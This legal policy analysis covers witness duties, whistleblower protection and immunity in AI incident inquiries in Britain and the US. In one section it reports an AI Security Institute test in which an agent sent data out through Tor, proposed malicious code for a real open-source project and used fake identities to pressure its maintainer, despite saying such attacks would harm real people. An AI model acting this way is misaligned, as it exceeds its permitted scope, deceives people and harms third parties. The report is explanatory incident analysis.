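Like the Arconic witnesses, the manager in San Francisco could safely ignore a section 21 notice, at least while he stays out of Britain. A US federal law lets courts order people to give evidence for a foreign "tribunal", but in 2022 the US Supreme Court limited this to bodies that adjudicate. A public inquiry doesn't decide anyone's legal rights, so it probably doesn't qualify. British police running a criminal investigation could ask American authorities for evidence under a treaty, and the inquiry might then obtain some of it from the police.

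Staff in London would therefore have to answer most of the questions about decisions made in California. The inquiry could compel the engineer to say what she knew about her manager's instructions. It could also order the British subsidiary to produce any documents it holds or has a right to possess, though the subsidiary might reply that the logs belong to its American parent.

If the manager decided to help, he would have less protection than the engineer. The notice can't be enforced in California, so his employer could argue that he spoke voluntarily and that any exception in his confidentiality agreement for legally required disclosures didn't apply. The American trade secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials, and California's whistleblower law may not cover them either. An undertaking from the British Attorney General wouldn't bind American prosecutors, who could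 watch his testimony online. The Grenfell undertaking similarly gave Arconic's staff no protection from the French statute.

He should therefore ask the company for written permission that names the inquiry and the subjects, and see an American criminal lawyer before he answers any questions. If the company refuses, the inquiry can question the company's executives in London about the refusal. Staff in Zurich are in a position closer to Arconic's because of the Swiss law on business secrets. They have a better reason to decline than an American does, but a chair may still ask them for evidence that the risk is real.

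### Inquiries without legal powers

Ministers can also set up a non-statutory inquiry, which is quicker to start and might well be the first response to an AI incident. It can't take evidence on oath or order anyone to attend or produce documents, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ministers attacked for setting up public inquiries with inadequate powers*. The engineer could refuse to give evidence without penalty, but she would also lose most of the protections described above. She would have no section 37 immunity from defamation claims and no right to a warning letter. Unless the inquiry was a royal commission or had some other statutory authority, the 1892 Act wouldn't protect her either. Payment for her lawyer would depend on what the government had agreed to fund. She could ask to delay her evidence in case a minister converted the inquiry into a statutory one. The Horizon inquiry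 began without legal powers in 2020 and gained them the following year, before it wrote to Jenkins.

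## How does a public official's position differ?

Officials who test or oversee AI systems have a stronger duty to tell the truth than a developer's staff do. They also risk prosecution if they reveal certain secrets, whatever their motive. Governments now run some of the riskiest AI tests themselves, so officials may have to explain their own decisions as well as a company's.

### The AI Security Institute's own incident

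On the morning of 28 July 2026, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute was running seven AI models on two simulated networks for hacking tests, to compare a new network with an existing one. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code for a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

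AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it accepted that its own choices had contributed to the actions. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside its scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no system monitored the tests as they ran. The institute also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as the models improved.

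On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Anthropic also said that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

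An investigator could therefore blame the model or the way the institute ran the test, and staff at the institute and the developer each have a reason to prefer the explanation that blames the other. Suppose ministers ordered a public inquiry and it called two witnesses in London, an official who set up the test and an engineer who prepared the model for the developer.

| | The official | The engineer |
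|---|---|---|
| Duty to speak | Must be truthful and correct errors; would have to come forward under the Hillsborough bill | Must answer what the inquiry orders her to answer |
| Lawyer | Usually the department's; a separate one if their interests conflict | The company's, if it offers, or her own |
| Confidentiality | Official Secrets Act 1989, Civil Service Code, the developer's secrets | Her contract and trade secret law |
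| Protection from retaliation | Employment Rights Act, unless the disclosure is a crime | The same |
| Sanction for silence | Discipline; prosecution for defying a section 21 notice; up to two years in prison under the bill | Possible discipline; prosecution for defying a section 21 notice |

### Duties and secrets in the British civil service

The institute is part of the science department, so its staff are generally civil servants. Under the Civil Service Code they must set out facts truthfully, correct errors as soon as possible and never knowingly mislead ministers or Parliament. They must also keep official information confidential, even after they leave, unless they have authority to release it. The Code doesn't require an official to volunteer evidence to an inquiry.

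An official who thinks a colleague or superior is breaking the Code can tell a manager or a nominated officer elsewhere in the department, and then complain to the Civil Service Commission, an independent body. Because the Code sets out this route, a report that follows it should count as a report to the employer under whistleblowing law.

Parliamentary committees have less direct access to officials than to company staff. Under long-standing government guidance, civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and under their direction, and the minister normally chooses who attends. If a committee asked for the official by name, the minister might send the official's director instead.

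Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose anything about security or intelligence that they learned at work. Other officials and government contractors commit an offence only if the disclosure is damaging. The Act also covers defence and international relations, and the maximum sentence is two years. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in the case of former MI5 officer David Shayler that acting in the public interest is no defence. Officials need authorisation to share protected information even with their own lawyers.

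Most facts about the July test, such as who approved internet access, probably fall outside the Act. Revealing a working method for breaking into networks is riskier, because the Act also covers information whose disclosure is likely to lead to a crime. Whistleblowing law does not protect a disclosure that is itself an offence.

An official who doesn't disclose official secrets may have some protection even for talking to the press. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, gave the BBC information about the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The department withdrew her security clearance and dismissed her because she couldn't do her job without it. In 2025 an employment tribunal ruled the dismissal unfair and accepted that going to the BBC had been reasonable, partly because another official's account was already public and ministers were disputing it. Her case didn't concern official secrets,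 and the decision doesn't bind other tribunals. But the case shows that a department can remove an official by withdrawing her clearance, without mentioning her disclosure.

### When an official needs a separate lawyer

At a public inquiry, the Government Legal Department usually acts for the official's department and helps that department's witnesses prepare. Most officials need no other legal help. Their lawyer costs them nothing and can get the files quickly.

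An official needs a separate lawyer if his account contradicts the department's. Suppose he says he asked for tighter internet controls in May and his director refused. The department's lawyers can't argue for both men, and they may already have drafted a statement in which the department accepts responsibility in general terms. The department can pay for a separate lawyer but doesn't have to. The official should ask as soon as he sees the conflict, and should explain it without describing his evidence in detail, since the people deciding on the money may be the people he is about to criticise. If the department refuses, he can ask the inquiry's chair to fund a lawyer.

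A risk of prosecution is an equally good reason to ask for separate legal representation. The department wants to show that it has learned lessons, which may involve admitting that someone broke the rules.

### The Hillsborough Law

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would require officials to volunteer the truth. It is named after the 1989 crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield, in which 97 Liverpool fans died. An independent inquiry found in 2012 that the police had covered up their mistakes and blamed the supporters. Lawless (2026) reported in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July.

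The text that the Commons sent to the House of Lords is UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*. If it were in force, the official would have to act as soon as he learned of an inquiry into the July test:

- He would have to notify the chair if he had grounds to believe that his acts or information were relevant, unless the chair had published an exception.
- Once the chair gave him a written direction, he would have to provide what he knew, point out anything especially significant and correct any errors he discovered.
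- He would have to do this promptly and "without favour" to his own position or anyone else's.

The duty would also cover former officials. It would apply to some ministerial inquiries that have no legal powers, if the minister confirms that the events concern the public. Officials, who can currently decline to help such inquiries, would then have to cooperate.

An official who breached the duty would commit an offence if he intended to impede the inquiry. Once he had received a direction, recklessness would be enough. The maximum sentence would be two years, and in England only the Director of Public Prosecutions could bring or approve a prosecution. The bill binds the Crown but exempts it from criminal liability. If the institute withheld its records, prosecutors could therefore charge the official or his superiors, but not the department.

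A separate offence would punish officials who intentionally or recklessly mislead the public through significant or repeated dishonesty about matters of serious concern. The dishonesty must have caused harm or been capable of causing it, and the official must have known, or ought to have known, that it was seriously improper. A press officer who passed on a false reassurance in good faith would not commit the offence, but an official who told reporters that an AI agent had not contacted real people, knowing that it had, might. The bill would also replace the common-law offence of misconduct in public office with two new offences, which carry maximum sentences of 10 and 14 years in prison.

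Bereaved families would get legal aid, without a means test, at inquests where a public authority is involved. If an AI system in a hospital contributed to a patient's death, the official who approved the system could face questions from the family's publicly funded lawyer. Officials called as witnesses would get no legal aid from this change. At inquiries, public authorities could hire lawyers only as far as is necessary and proportionate, taking into account what the families can afford. That limit applies to lawyers acting for the authority, so it shouldn't stop a department from paying for an official's separate lawyer.

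### The intelligence services

A dispute over how the duty of candour should apply to spies delayed the bill for months. In January 2026 the government proposed that intelligence staff should give evidence only with their service head's approval. Campaigners objected that the heads could hide serious failures, while ministers argued that the services often hold information given to them in confidence. According to The Independent's *Hillsborough Law amendment pulled amid fears over opt-out for spies*, Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, warned that the amendment created "too broad an opt-out", and the government withdrew it. The Commons passed a revised version in July, when Burnham was about to become prime minister.

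In the revised version, intelligence staff give protected information to the head of their service, who must pass it to the inquiry. The head can delay by applying for restrictions on disclosure, or by asking a minister to convert an informal inquiry into a statutory one. The head could no longer simply veto disclosure, but an inquiry would still depend on the head to recognise which information matters.

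These rules could affect officials outside the intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. If the centre had warned the institute about a hacking method, an official at the institute wouldn't have to notify an inquiry when doing so would reveal the warning. The institute would instead have to tell GCHQ that it had relied on the exemption, and GCHQ would have to notify the inquiry.

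### Is the bill law yet?

The bill reached the Lords on 16 July, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). Mondaq later reported that it was at second reading, when the Lords debate a bill's general principles. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Even after royal assent, the main duties would not begin until a date ministers choose, but they would then apply to inquiries already under way. An official giving evidence today should rely on the Civil Service Code and the Inquiries Act.

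### Would a developer that supplies the government have the same duty?

The bill's duty of candour sometimes applies to private companies, because it extends to anyone who had a "relevant public responsibility" in connection with an incident. A company can have such a responsibility because it provided a service under a direct contract with a public authority, in a way that significantly affected the public, or because it had a health and safety responsibility towards the people affected. The government's example of a company that could be covered is a supplier of defective software in a scandal like the Post Office's.

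| Situation | Would the duty probably apply to the developer? |
|---|---|
| It sells an AI triage system directly to a hospital trust, and the system harms patients | Yes |
| A consultancy buys the model and builds the triage system for the trust | Yes for the consultancy; the developer has no direct contract |
| It lends a model to the AI Security Institute for testing | Doubtful |
| Its agents escape from a private test and disrupt a hospital | Only if it had a health and safety responsibility |

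In the July incident, the institute got the models through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic could argue that it supplied no service, that the institute ran the test, and that one attempted attack on a software project had no significant effect on the public. Even if the agreement counted as a contract, the argument about public effect would be hard to answer.

Health and safety law might bring in more companies. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect outsiders from risks from their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. If escaped agents shut down a hospital's systems, an inquiry's chair could argue that the developer had this duty. The developer would probably reply that Parliament wrote the Act for factories and building sites. Employees must also take reasonable care of people their work may affect, so the engineer might have to come forward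 personally. Courts have yet to consider either argument.

The duty also has geographic limits. For acts outside the United Kingdom, the bill's offence covers only British nationals, residents and bodies formed under British law. Prosecutors could use it against an American company's London subsidiary, but not against the company itself or an American manager for what they withheld in San Francisco.

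### Objections to a duty of candour

A duty to volunteer the truth conflicts with the right not to incriminate oneself. The bill deals with this by preserving the privileges that inquiry witnesses already have. But the right covers only crimes, so an official would still have to volunteer a mistake that might get him fired.

The new offences make the problem harder because an official who had recklessly misled the public about a test could refuse to correct the record, since the correction would be evidence against him. The duty might then be weakest for those with the most to admit. Supporters can answer that the same is true of every inquiry today, and that his colleagues, who have nothing to fear from the facts, would have to come forward without waiting for the chair to find them.

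Others worry about defensive record-keeping. Staff with doubts about internet access may raise them by telephone, or not at all, if a written record could one day reach an inquiry. Lawyers may also edit every statement until it contains nothing useful.

The bill punishes withholding information from an inquiry, not making a wrong decision. A junior tester who wrote "should we still be giving these agents the open internet?" would be glad to have the message, while the director who ignored it would have more reason to avoid writing things down. But the duty covers what he remembers as well as what he wrote, and concealing or destroying a relevant document is already an offence under the Inquiries Act. Experience in healthcare suggests some caution about how much the duty would help or harm. English healthcare providers have had a duty of candour towards patients since 2014, though it binds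 the organisation and not each employee. Many respondents to a 2024 government review thought providers followed it inconsistently.

The bill also requires a chair to consult the department before directing one of its officials to give evidence. That protects junior staff from pointless demands, but it gives the department an early chance to argue that an awkward witness isn't needed.

### What American officials may disclose

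The United States has no equivalent of the Hillsborough bill. Federal ethics rules require employees to report waste, fraud, abuse and corruption to the appropriate authorities, but staying silent isn't normally a crime. American law focuses more on protecting officials who choose to speak.

The closest American counterpart to the institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests advanced models. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects CAISI's federal employees when they disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They don't have to report to a particular recipient, so a CAISI scientist can generally tell a journalist, which an engineer at a private developer can't safely do.

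Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency planned to take marshals off some overnight flights to save money. The agency dismissed him for revealing sensitive security information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for him. Federal whistleblower law doesn't protect public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law", and the Court held that an agency's own regulations don't count as law for this purpose.

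Officials who test AI models can lose whistleblower protection if a statute prohibits their disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. An agency could argue that a tester who gave a reporter details of a model's design has no whistleblower protection. It would be safer for her to describe the danger without revealing the design. Classified information can't be given to the press at all.

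Since 1912 federal employees have also had a right to petition Congress and give it information, now in section 7211 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Agencies may not interfere with this right, but the section provides no remedy, so an employee who suffers retaliation usually relies on the 1989 Act. Congress has also regularly barred the use of federal money to pay an official who stops a colleague from contacting its members. A CAISI scientist who calls a senator's office is therefore much better protected than an engineer at the developer who does the same.

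### Weaker appeals since 2025

These rights depend on the bodies that enforce them. A federal whistleblower complains to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. If it doesn't help within 120 days, she can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment cases. The test for whether her report caused her dismissal is much like California's.

President Trump removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board in early 2025. For about half of that year, the board had too few members to decide appeals. It has since regained a quorum, but employees who win there may wonder how independent it will remain in cases where the government has a lot at stake.

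In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, finalised a new job category for staff who influence policy, called Schedule Policy/Career. It expected about 50,000 jobs to move into the category. People in these jobs can't appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and their own agencies, not the Office of Special Counsel, handle their complaints of retaliation. Unions have challenged the change in court. A scientist at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) who only runs tests seems unlikely to be placed in the category, but one who drafts standards or advises on regulation could be. She should check how her agency has classified her job before reporting anything.

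Federal employees in their first year or two usually can't appeal against an ordinary dismissal. This may affect many staff at CAISI, which is a young organisation. New employees can still bring a whistleblower claim, so putting a report in writing is even more important for them.

### Compelled answers and government lawyers

Unlike a private employer, the government faces a constitutional limit when it compels its staff to answer questions. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), investigators told police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets that they would lose their jobs if they refused to answer. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors couldn't use the officers' answers against them.

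*Kalkines v. United States* (1973) concerned a customs official suspected of taking a bribe. The court held that an agency may dismiss an employee for refusing to answer only if it has made clear that prosecutors can't use the answers. An American official should therefore ask whether an interview with agency investigators is voluntary or compulsory before it begins. Prosecutors can use what she says in a voluntary interview. If the interview is compulsory, she should get that assurance in writing, and must then answer truthfully, because the protection doesn't cover lies.

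The Justice Department can provide a federal official with a lawyer. Under a federal regulation, 28 CFR 50.15, it may represent current and former employees who are personally sued or subpoenaed, including before Congress. The official's acts must appear to fall within the scope of her job, and the department must decide that representing her serves the interests of the United States. It won't defend her against federal criminal charges. If its interests conflict with hers, it may pay for a private lawyer instead.

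An official applies for government representation through her agency, so the agency will learn that she is a witness. The lawyers who handle the request must keep what she tells them confidential. But an official who intends to criticise the administration may not want its lawyers to represent her, and the House's rules exclude agency lawyers from depositions. She could turn instead to the charities that help private-sector whistleblowers or to a federal employees' union.

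### Contractors and secondees

Many people who test AI for a government are not its employees. Their protection depends on who employs them, sometimes more than on what they know.

| Position | Whistleblower law in Britain | Whistleblower law in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Government employee | Employment Rights Act | Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Employee of a government contractor | Employment Rights Act | Federal contractor law, 41 U.S.C. 4712 |
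| Developer's employee on loan to government | Employment Rights Act, perhaps against both organisations | Mostly state law, unless the agency appoints them |
| Intelligence officer | Excluded from the Employment Rights Act | Separate rules that the agencies largely enforce themselves |

In the United States, a contractor's employee complains to the agency's inspector general, not to the Office of Special Counsel. If the agency denies relief, or 210 days pass without a decision, she can sue. The law protecting contractors' employees covers contracts and grants, so a developer that lends CAISI a model under a research agreement may fall outside it. The law also protects only disclosures made to certain people. These include agency employees who oversee the contract, but probably not a CAISI scientist with no such role.

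Secondees are the hardest to classify. Suppose a London developer lends an engineer to the AI Security Institute for a year. If she handles classified material, the Official Secrets Act is likely to cover her as a civil servant or a government contractor. The Hillsborough bill would also treat her as a public official, because its definition includes people who exercise functions on an authority's behalf. After returning to the developer, she would still have to volunteer what she had learned at the institute but not what she knew only from the developer, though few people could reliably separate the two after a year.

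The loan could also improve her protection. The institute isn't a prescribed body, but it may count as her employer alongside the developer if it largely sets the terms of her work. She could then tell her manager at the institute about a danger in the developer's model and argue that she had reported it to an employer.

American agencies can borrow staff from universities and non-profit organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but not from ordinary companies. An engineer from an AI developer would normally have to join an agency as a federal appointee or as a guest researcher who stays on the company's payroll. The appointment would give her stronger whistleblower protection, while a guest researcher would have to rely mainly on state law. But federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect their own financial interests, so as an appointee she might have to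 sell her shares in the developer or avoid working on its models.

A secondee should settle three things in writing before the secondment begins: who pays for her lawyer if an investigator contacts her, which organisation can discipline her for what she says, and what she may tell each organisation about the other. If an incident happens before these are settled, each organisation will have reasons to leave them to the other, and she should hire a lawyer whom neither chose.

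## Should witnesses be promised that their evidence will not be used against them?

A witness who explains her own part in an AI incident usually has no guarantee that others won't use her words to sue, dismiss or prosecute her. In aviation and health care, some laws limit how others can use what safety investigators learn. The argument for a similar promise after AI incidents runs roughly as follows:

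1. Witnesses who fear blame withhold facts.
2. Investigators need those facts to prevent another accident.
3. Evidence given to a safety investigation should therefore stay out of proceedings that assign blame.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) calls for anonymous, "no-fault" AI incident reporting. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the scholar Chatzipanagiotis wants the EU to separate reports under its AI Act from liability, as aviation does.

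The two premises do not by themselves justify the promise. It must also remove the fear that actually keeps witnesses quiet, and the facts it brings out must be worth what victims and prosecutors lose.

### Fear and missing facts

AI staff have good reason to fear blame, because the law is unsettled. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes how lawmakers and lawyers are still debating whether to hold developers liable for their agents' hacks under computer-crime law, consumer-protection rules or new legislation. No lawyer can rule out that the engineer who approved the open route committed an offence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists unresolved legal questions among the things that discourage full reporting.

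Witnesses who fear prosecution sometimes testify without such a promise, as Gareth Jenkins, the Horizon engineer, eventually did at the inquiry. An AI engineer may also fear losing her job and equity more than she fears being prosecuted, and a rule about evidence in court would not protect her from that.

How much investigators need a witness depends on the question. Logs can show which systems the agents attacked, if the company still has the logs, but many developers keep data only briefly or not at all. Logs rarely show that somebody saw the same problem earlier. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody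 had a system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Similarly, before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team had noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet.

### Crashes and chemical accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulates airlines.

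An NTSB witness may bring one representative of her choosing to an interview. FindLaw's *Representation during an interview* gives the rule: the representative may be a lawyer and may advise her, but may not add to her evidence or argue for her employer. The investigator can remove a representative who does. If an AI engineer interviewed under the same rule chose the company's lawyer, that lawyer could not represent the company's interests during the interview.

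The NTSB lets organisations with useful expertise, such as an aircraft's manufacturer, join an investigation as "parties". The form they sign bars lawyers and people who represent claimants from acting for a party. This keeps the work technical, but the manufacturer's engineers still get an inside view that the victims' families don't.

Section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code also bars any part of the Board's report from being used in a civil suit for damages. This mainly stops lawyers from telling a jury that the government has already decided who caused the crash, and it gives witnesses limited protection. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) applies the bar to the report containing the Board's own conclusions, including the probable cause, and defines the investigators' factual report separately. Litigants can use the factual report, and the NTSB usually publishes its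 interviews with witnesses. The section also doesn't cover criminal trials.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents such as refinery explosions, has more detailed rules about lawyers. Under eCFR's *Administrative Investigations* (2001), a subpoenaed witness has a right to a lawyer, who may object only that a question is outside the investigation's scope or that a privilege covers the answer. A voluntary witness has no right to a lawyer, although the investigator may allow one, so a cooperative engineer would do better to ask for a subpoena.

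The chemical board also restricts pool counsel. At voluntary interviews, a lawyer needs the board's consent to represent several witnesses. At a deposition, the board may exclude a lawyer who represents multiple interests if it has "concrete evidence" that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the investigation. It must give written reasons within five working days. The witness then has five days to appeal, and an appeal suspends the subpoena. She can also ask for time to find another lawyer. An AI board could adopt these rules almost unchanged.

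### NASA's reporting system

The Aviation Safety Reporting System deals mostly with mistakes that didn't end in an accident. After the TWA crash, the FAA first tried to collect reports of such mistakes itself. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), pilots distrusted the FAA, partly because they believed that it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions. In 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

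A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA a written report. If the report describes a crime or an accident, staff forward it to the authorities with the pilot's name. Otherwise, an analyst may phone the pilot for details and then removes anything that could identify the pilot. The pilot keeps a receipt, which they can show the FAA if it finds out about the mistake another way.

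The promise was originally very broad. One report filed in time protected everyone involved in the incident from FAA discipline, with exceptions for matters such as recklessness and gross negligence. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending what he called "blanket immunity". Pilots' organisations protested, and he settled for a compromise. According to NASA, the waiver now applies only if:

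- the violation was inadvertent;
- it doesn't raise doubts about the person's competence or qualifications;
- the authorities haven't found the person guilty of another violation in the past five years;
- the person reported it within ten days.

Even then, the waiver removes the penalty, such as a suspended licence, but not the finding of violation, as the pilots' association AOPA explains.

These conditions would probably exclude the AI engineer, because she left the route open deliberately and her test ended in a break-in. The scheme would suit the tester who noticed, before anything had happened, that the monitoring software was broken. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. NASA receives reports from thousands of crews who fly similar planes, while a report about an unreleased model's behaviour might identify the developer, or even the team, after an analyst had removed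 identifying details.

### England's health investigators

England goes much further. The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which studies serious risks to patients and is not allowed to assign blame. Unpublished information that the body gathers, including what staff say in interviews, is "protected material" under the Act, and disclosing it is generally a crime punishable by a fine. The body's final reports are inadmissible in civil, criminal, employment and professional disciplinary proceedings unless the High Court orders otherwise.

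The investigators can compel staff to give an interview, although a person may withhold anything that might incriminate them. The investigators can also pass on information to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety. Anyone else who wants a witness's account, including the police or a bereaved family, must normally apply to the High Court. The judge weighs the interests of justice against the risk of deterring future witnesses and harming efforts to make care safer. EU law on air accidents involves a similar balance for witness statements and bars safety investigators from apportioning blame, according to legalblog.ie's *Aviation Safety [EU]*.

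The protection covers what the investigators hold, but not the hospital's own records. A family can still obtain the medical notes and question the nurse in court. Under the same rule, an AI developer's logs and messages would remain available after an incident to anyone who could already lawfully obtain them.

| | Could a victim use the engineer's account in a lawsuit? | Could a regulator or prosecutor use it? | Could her employer use it? |
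|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB rules | Yes, if the NTSB publishes her interview | Yes | Yes |
| NASA's reporting system | Probably not, because it becomes anonymous | The FAA waives some penalties; crimes and accidents are excluded | Only if it can identify her |
| England's health investigators | Only if the High Court allows it | Only if the High Court allows it | Only if the High Court allows it |

### Does protection make people more candid?

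NASA's system has collected more than 2.3 million reports in 50 years, an average of about 3,800 a month, and now generally receives over 10,000 a month. Reporting has grown a great deal even though the FAA narrowed its waiver in 1979, so a limited promise evidently doesn't prevent frequent reporting. The growth doesn't show that the waiver caused the reporting, since air traffic also grew and filing a report became easier.

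The FAA's failure before NASA took over is a little more informative. But NASA took over at about the same time as pilots' organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members, so nobody can isolate the effect of immunity. The FAA's earlier study of near collisions had also suggested that anonymity strongly affected people's willingness to report. In a 1979 evaluation, pilots' and industry groups mostly said that the system had made flying safer, while the FAA's answers were largely negative. Neither side was neutral, because the pilots' and industry groups benefited from the waiver and the FAA wanted to enforce its rules.

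A 2001 Danish law promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported incidents, and made failure to report an offence. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, wrote that reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose only to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports concerned less serious events. The comparison had no control group, and the threat of a fine may have increased reporting as much as the promise did.

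The number of reports can also fall without a clear cause. An American programme for military aircrew was heading for 543 reports in 2025, down 21% from 688 the year before, according to The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026). The article discusses fewer flying hours, paperwork and ignorance of the programme's value as possible causes, but doesn't settle on one.

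All these figures count voluntary reports and don't measure whether a witness tells the whole truth in an interview after a disaster, when she may have much more to lose. No controlled study appears to have tested that. The evidence makes it plausible that protection encourages people to report small mistakes, but it offers little support for promising the AI engineer immunity to get a franker account.

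### How immunity spoiled the case against Oliver North

Oliver North worked for the National Security Council, the White House's foreign policy staff. He had helped sell arms to Iran and send some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987 he testified to Congress about it for six days on live television, under use immunity.

To keep Oliver North's immunised testimony from influencing their case, the prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had before he testified, and tried to avoid seeing or reading what he said. A jury convicted him on three charges in 1989. In *United States v. North* (1990), a federal appeals court set the convictions aside because the trial judge hadn't adequately checked whether the testimony had influenced the other witnesses. The prosecutors had to show, witness by witness and if necessary line by line, that it had not. In 1991 Robert McFarlane, North's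 former superior, said that watching the testimony had affected his own evidence. The prosecutor then dropped the case.

A televised hearing could cause the same problem in an AI case. The engineer's colleagues are the most likely witnesses against her, and most of them would watch her testify. If Congress gave her immunity, prosecutors might have to prove that each colleague was remembering the events themselves and not the broadcast. Committees could reduce the problem by questioning her in private, or by waiting until prosecutors had recorded the other witnesses' accounts.

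A narrower promise would also help. Use immunity has to cover derived evidence because it overrides a witness's right to silence, but a safety board interviewing a willing witness could promise less, for example that nobody may quote her interview against her. Prosecutors could still follow up what she said, much as they could after the British undertakings at Grenfell. She would be less protected, but a colleague could read her account without putting a prosecution at risk.

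### Victims, companies and recklessness

Suppose escaped AI agents shut down a hospital's systems and a patient dies. Her family would learn that an engineer had explained everything to investigators, but that they couldn't hear the explanation. They might reasonably care more about hearing it than about protecting future patients. The sub-postmasters at the Horizon inquiry disagreed about a similar trade-off, so a government can't assume it knows which answer victims will want.

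Separate fact-finding can meet part of the objection, because the family could still sue, the police could still investigate, and both could use the original logs and messages. According to *Beyond Training*, aviation keeps the operator, the regulator and the investigator apart because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. However, separation may mean that two sets of investigators question the same frightened people about the same incident.

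Companies might also exploit the protection. A developer could encourage its staff to tell the safety board everything, then refuse to discuss the same events with a court because they were "part of a protected investigation". The law should therefore protect a person's statement to the board but not the facts in it, as legal privilege does. It should also protect only individuals. A company doesn't need the same reassurance as an employee who could go to prison, and it has far more money for lawyers.

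Recklessness is harder to deal with, because the engineer can't be sure before she speaks whether a prosecutor will call her approval a mistake or reckless. Most people would accept that a promise shouldn't cover someone who knowingly exposed hospitals to danger, but an exception broad enough to satisfy victims may frighten the witness investigators need. A clearer rule would exclude only deliberate harm, lying to the board and destroying evidence. Prosecutors could still charge recklessness using evidence they found themselves.

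The promise needs to be in a statute, whatever it covers. Airlines run reporting programmes under agreements with the FAA and pilots' unions, and courts have disagreed about whether the reports are confidential. In 1997 a federal judge in Florida gave such reports qualified protection in a case over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a judge in Kentucky ordered the airline Comair to hand them over to the families of people killed in a crash at Lexington.

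### Proposals for an AI incident board

Two bills in Congress would create an investigation board. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026. The board's five members could subpoena witnesses and would investigate serious cyber incidents, including hacks by AI agents, as well as near misses. The board would work "without assigning legal fault or liability" (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Organisations and individuals could also report near misses voluntarily and anonymously (ExecutiveGov, *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). The tester with the broken monitoring software could use that channel if what she saw counted as a cybersecurity near miss.

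The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced in the House on 18 November, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The board would need a majority vote to open a case and could not enforce rules. Reports differ on how the bill would affect liability. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says the board's reviews "would not assign civil or criminal liability". ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a stronger rule, under which nobody would face liability based on the findings.

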